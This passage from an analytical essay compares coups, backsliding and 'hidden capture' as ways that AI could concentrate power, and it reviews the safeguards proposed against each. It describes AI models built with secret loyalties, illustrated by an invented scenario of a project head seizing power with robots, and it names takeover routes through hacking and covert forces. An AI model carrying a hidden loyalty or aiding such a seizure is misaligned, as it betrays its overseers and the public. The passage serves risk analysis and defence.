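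The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* also counts plots that never got as far as an attempt. It lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 conspiracies. Leaving out the conspiracies, there were about 11 coup attempts a year worldwide, and slightly more than half succeeded. The conspiracies are the closest match to hidden capture, because the plotters were still working in secret when someone stopped them. But the list leaves out plots that nobody discovered, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such plotters get caught.

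According to *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026), soldiers lead most coups and civilians lead only a few. High-ranking officers are the largest group among these leaders. The head of an AI company would therefore be a very unusual coup leader.

The harm done by coups varies enormously. After the 1973 coup in Chile, the military regime killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people, and General Pinochet held power until 1990, when he stepped down after losing a referendum. In Portugal, officers overthrew a dictatorship in 1974 and democracy followed.

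### Coups without soldiers

Even attempted coups are rare in established democracies. In their report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar attribute this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. Even a dictator depends on people who can refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence in three ways.

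A leader could replace people with AI systems that openly obey only the leader. For example, a president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The designers might then train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, which could give that person control of them. Finally, exclusive access to much stronger AI would help a small group plan, design weapons and break into computer systems.

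Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to turn these advantages into military force. A leader could order loyal machines to act, activate a secret loyalty, hack into the army's systems, or quickly build a new force in secret. Building a new force would work even if the army had no autonomous weapons. None of these methods requires control of the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units did not intervene.

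One of their invented stories begins much like Hadshar's story about Apex. In 2030 the US government merges AI development into a single project under Dr Nathan Reeves. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that obey only him and has them build a secret loyalty into every later model. The army then buys drones and tanks that depend on those models. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

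Apex and Reeves both rely on secret loyalties and on AI that outsiders cannot match, but only Reeves needs weapons. Hidden capture could therefore happen earlier, because slanting a memo requires less capable AI than automating an army. The models that officials already use could slant memos if someone tampered with them, whereas Davidson and colleagues say their coups require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025.

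Hidden capture is also harder than a coup in that it may have to stay secret for years, while a coup leader needs secrecy only until the day of the coup. The coup leader can use force afterwards, but someone who secretly controls a legislature has to keep getting votes from people who could refuse.

### Democratic backsliding

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate democracy around the world. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to identify countries that are "autocratizing", or becoming substantially less democratic. A country qualifies if small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

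They found 44 such countries in 2025, home to a record 41% of the world's population. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 no longer are. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. However, their list includes only declines still under way. Countries leave it when they recover, as Mauritius did, or settle into stable autocracy, as Russia did, so the share of declining democracies that eventually break down could be higher or lower than 15 in 28.

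Backsliding usually takes about a decade, and much of it happens in public. Of the 44 governments, 32 censor the media and 30 repress civil society groups. A leader can often defend each step as legal, and may have won an election by promising it. Hungary has declined the most among countries that were not recent democracies. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took office in 2010, but since 2018 V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections but not fair ones.

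Backsliding has generally been less violent than the democratic collapses of the twentieth century, according to Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, whose findings Re: Russia summarises. But it can still be brutal. Between 2015 and 2025, governments in 33 countries substantially increased their use of torture against political opponents.

Eleven countries left V-Dem's list of countries becoming less democratic in the latest report. Four had recovered or nearly recovered, five had stopped declining without recovering, and two were near the threshold. Ten countries are now reversing an earlier decline. They include Brazil and Poland, where voters removed the governing party in 2022 and 2023 respectively.

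The United States joined the list this year. Nord and colleagues report that only six one-year drops anywhere since 2000 were larger than the fall in its rating in 2025. Five of those came from military coups and the sixth from the Tunisian president's seizure of power. They blame a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, and they rate Congress's ability to restrain the executive a third lower than the year before. Their rating of American elections hardly changed. These are expert judgements about a single year, and V-Dem may revise them. The best-known frontier developers are American, so the strength of the checks on an American president affects how safely the government could use their models.

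AI could help an elected leader remove checks on their power. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments have many legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. With enough AI workers, a tax agency could audit every donor to the opposition. The leader could also use AI to replace civil servants who might refuse such an order or tell a newspaper about it.

V-Dem's ratings would probably miss a hidden capture. Its definition of electoral democracy requires elected officials to hold real power, so a country secretly run by insiders would not qualify. But the experts who rate countries for V-Dem would have no reason to mark it down if elections were fair and the press was free.

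### Open rule by the rich

No one keeps a list of oligarchies to compare with the lists of coups, partly because scholars disagree about how much influence the rich must have before they count as rulers. The clearest cases come from times when the law gave power to the rich. In 1815 Britain's Parliament, which landowners dominated, restricted grain imports, which kept the price of bread high and raised landowners' incomes. It was obvious who gained, but most people who bought bread could not vote. Parliament repealed the restrictions in 1846 and removed the last property requirements for male voters in parliamentary elections in 1918.

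Open oligarchy can last for centuries. In 1297 Venice began to restrict membership of its Great Council to certain families, and their descendants governed until Napoleon conquered the city in 1797. Ruling openly did not weaken their hold on power, because the people they excluded had no legal way to replace them.

In a modern democracy the poor can vote, so a rich minority has more reason to hide what it is doing. That reason would largely disappear if voters were content, as in the scenario Hadshar described in her interview.

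### Capture with no plotters

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people losing control of their institutions even though nobody tries to take it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human workers and human minds. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up roughly 70% of the economy.

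If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. People will have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear. As wages shrink, workers will be able to buy less, and governments will depend less on their taxes. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that wealth on changing laws and public opinion, which helps them replace still more people. Normally a government might correct a harmful market, or an angry public might correct the government, but Kulveit and colleagues think each would be losing the power to correct the others.

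Following an honest AI system's advice could produce a result that looks very much like capture. Suppose a finance ministry replaces most of its economists with such a system and tells it to recommend whichever taxes will produce the most growth. Data centres are the fastest-growing industry, so the system recommends lower taxes on them, and the ministry accepts because neighbouring countries are doing the same. After ten budgets, the tax code strongly favours a few AI companies. Elections continue, but no party dares to reverse the policy because the companies now pay for most public services.

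An investigator would find no bribe or secret loyalty in this ministry. The model would pass a matched-control test, since it treats every company alike. Carpenter and Moss would not call it regulatory capture either, because the industry did not set out to cause it. One way to distinguish this case from hidden capture is that removing the plotters in a hidden capture should change the policy, while new leaders at the finance ministry would face the same pressures and probably make the same decisions.

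For the same reason, publicity would do less good. Even if a newspaper described the whole process accurately, every company would still have a reason to automate. But nobody would need to conceal the process, so economists could watch labour's share of income fall year by year, and voters would get more warning than they would of a secret plot.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that anyone who resists will lose out to those who do not. A company that falls behind can go bankrupt, but countries seldom disappear because they grow slowly. A rich country could keep people in charge of its ministries for a long time if it accepted lower growth. Doing so would be much harder if a hostile neighbour were using AI to build a stronger army.

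*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that handing decisions to AI does not by itself make people powerless, because they may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the institution that uses it. In the example, that depends mostly on whether the ministry still employs anyone who could write a budget without the AI.

### Which is worse?

Hidden capture has usually done less harm than a violent coup, because it needs no soldiers and leaves in place courts and elections that can undo it. Fujimori's government collapsed within months of the first leaked tape, and Ohio repealed its nuclear subsidy before customers had paid it. Many groups that secretly capture policy also have limited aims. FirstEnergy wanted money for its power plants and had no obvious wish to run the state.

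The opposing argument is that people cannot resist hidden capture if they do not know about it. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television. Crowds went to the parliament, some legislators climbed its fence to get in, and within about three hours parliament had voted to end martial law. Yoon's attempt failed partly because everyone learned of it at once. People would have no such warning if a captured committee quietly dropped a bill.

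Hidden capture could also prepare for something worse. A group that secretly influenced legislation might first get a law passed that makes its company the army's only AI supplier, then another that weakens the auditors. Each law would look ordinary, but together they would give Reeves most of what he needed.

How much this matters depends on how often a hidden capture would lead to a seizure of power. Suppose a typical capture does 1 unit of harm and a permanent seizure of power would do 100. If one capture in 100 led to a seizure, the seizures would add as much expected harm as the captures themselves. If one in 20 did, they would add five times as much.

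Nobody knows what proportion of hidden captures lead to a coup. The schemes in Ohio and South Africa did not lead to an armed takeover, and in Peru the army closed Congress years before most of the documented bribes. Captors who are already getting what they want have a good reason to avoid a coup, since they could lose everything. But none of these past captors supplied the software that ran a country's army. The past cases therefore support treating hidden capture as the lesser danger when the captor is a power company looking for a subsidy, but they are much weaker evidence about an AI company whose models are used throughout the government and armed forces.

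### Could AI make any of this permanent?

Repressive governments have usually ended because the ruler died, allies turned against them, people refused to obey, or another country defeated them. AI could weaken all of these checks, and both Hadshar and Davidson and colleagues think AI could keep a regime in power indefinitely.

But a hidden captor could not use AI so openly. Replacing soldiers and officials with loyal machines would be obvious, and so would ignoring an election result. To stay hidden, the captor would have to leave voters and judges with the power to end the scheme.

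Even a small yearly chance of failure adds up. If a scheme has a 5% chance of ending each year, the chance that it survives 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To have an even chance of lasting a century, it would need a yearly risk below 0.7%. It could last forever only if the risk kept falling. If the yearly risk is 5% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the chance that the scheme never ends is about 36%. So it matters most whether people in power could use their position to keep making themselves safer, for example by appointing judges or buying up newspapers. A ruler with an automated army probably could, but someone hiding behind an elected parliament would have a harder time, because each new protection might reveal the scheme.

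The main reason to doubt this reassurance is speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the twentieth century had run ten times faster, they note, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. At that rate, a four-year parliamentary term would contain forty years of technological change. Hadshar fears that elections could then come too rarely to have much influence. By the time voters remove a government, it might already have made decisions that its successor cannot reverse.

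A regime that depended on AI would also have to trust it for centuries. Hadshar notes that people may hesitate to use AI to seize power if they fear the AI will turn on them.

Sienicki and Sienicki say that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic way to get it back. No past hidden capture has removed every realistic way to regain influence, and most coups haven't either. But AI might remove ways of recovering power that people have always been able to rely on, such as strikes and mutinies, so the past may be a poor guide.

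### How experts rank concentrated power

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries compared 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see everyone else's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

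The specialists estimated how much harm each risk within their expertise would cause over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Power centralization" ranked fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the order at the top means little. On average, the specialists gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 11% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. When asked to name their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 23.5% included it. Only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often, at 26.8%.

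The question went well beyond hidden capture, covering any AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. A coup would qualify, and so might a company that simply became extremely rich. The specialists could call an outcome catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is fairly low, at about $12 for each person alive, so someone who gave a high probability may have been thinking of job losses rather than damage to elections.

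The 18% figure is also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than the best forecasters do. The specialists disagreed more about power centralization than about risks such as cybercrime, which have a track record.

For most of the risks, they gave AI developers, governments and other rule-makers the main responsibility for prevention. This is awkward when the risk is concentrated power, because developers and governments are also the most likely to end up with too much of it.

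### Restraining companies without freeing governments

Hadshar warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official. Suppose a law says no company may release a new frontier model without one minister's approval. The minister could block a model that had a secret loyalty. But they could also hint that approval will come faster if the model is more favorable to the government, and a company that had spent billions on the model would find it hard to refuse.

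Leaving companies alone has the opposite problem. Anthropic's independence from the government allowed it to refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance. A much more powerful company could use the same independence to ignore the law. In another of the stories by Davidson and colleagues, the government tries to break up an AI monopoly, and the company's chief executive responds by having robots build an army of small drones.

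Merging all frontier AI development into one national project sharpens the dilemma. It could end the race between companies, leave more money for safety and make the models harder to steal. Hadshar adds that concentrating dangerous capabilities in one place could reduce the risk of someone using AI to build a biological weapon. But a single project would have no equally advanced rival to check its models, and every ministry would depend on it. Davidson and colleagues therefore oppose centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If it happens, they want courts, the legislature and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and several companies to sell access to its models.

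Some measures, such as dividing the power to approve or block a model, would restrain both companies and governments. The law could require a regulator to publish its reasons and defend them in court, and an evaluator that answers to the legislature could test the models that ministers use. Ministers could then no longer punish a company in private, and befriending one minister would not be enough for a company to escape inspection.

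Contracts could also give each side a veto over dangerous uses. Davidson and colleagues think this is fairly practical, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. But a large customer can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, as the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. These limits would hold better if a law applied them to every supplier.

For military AI, they recommend several independent suppliers and a rule that no one person may command enough machines to stage a coup. Large operations could require approval from several senior officers. This would stop a president as well as an AI executive, but it might slow the army in a real emergency.

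Transparency also helps guard against abuses by both companies and governments. If developers had to disclose what their best internal models can do and who is using them, outsiders could notice an executive using thousands of AI agents for a private project, or a president's office using them to plan an election campaign. Some of this information would be too sensitive to publish, but Davidson and colleagues would share it with legislators from all the major parties. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, so that no single government controls all of them.

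A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Even a safeguard that someone could eventually remove may be enough to deter them.
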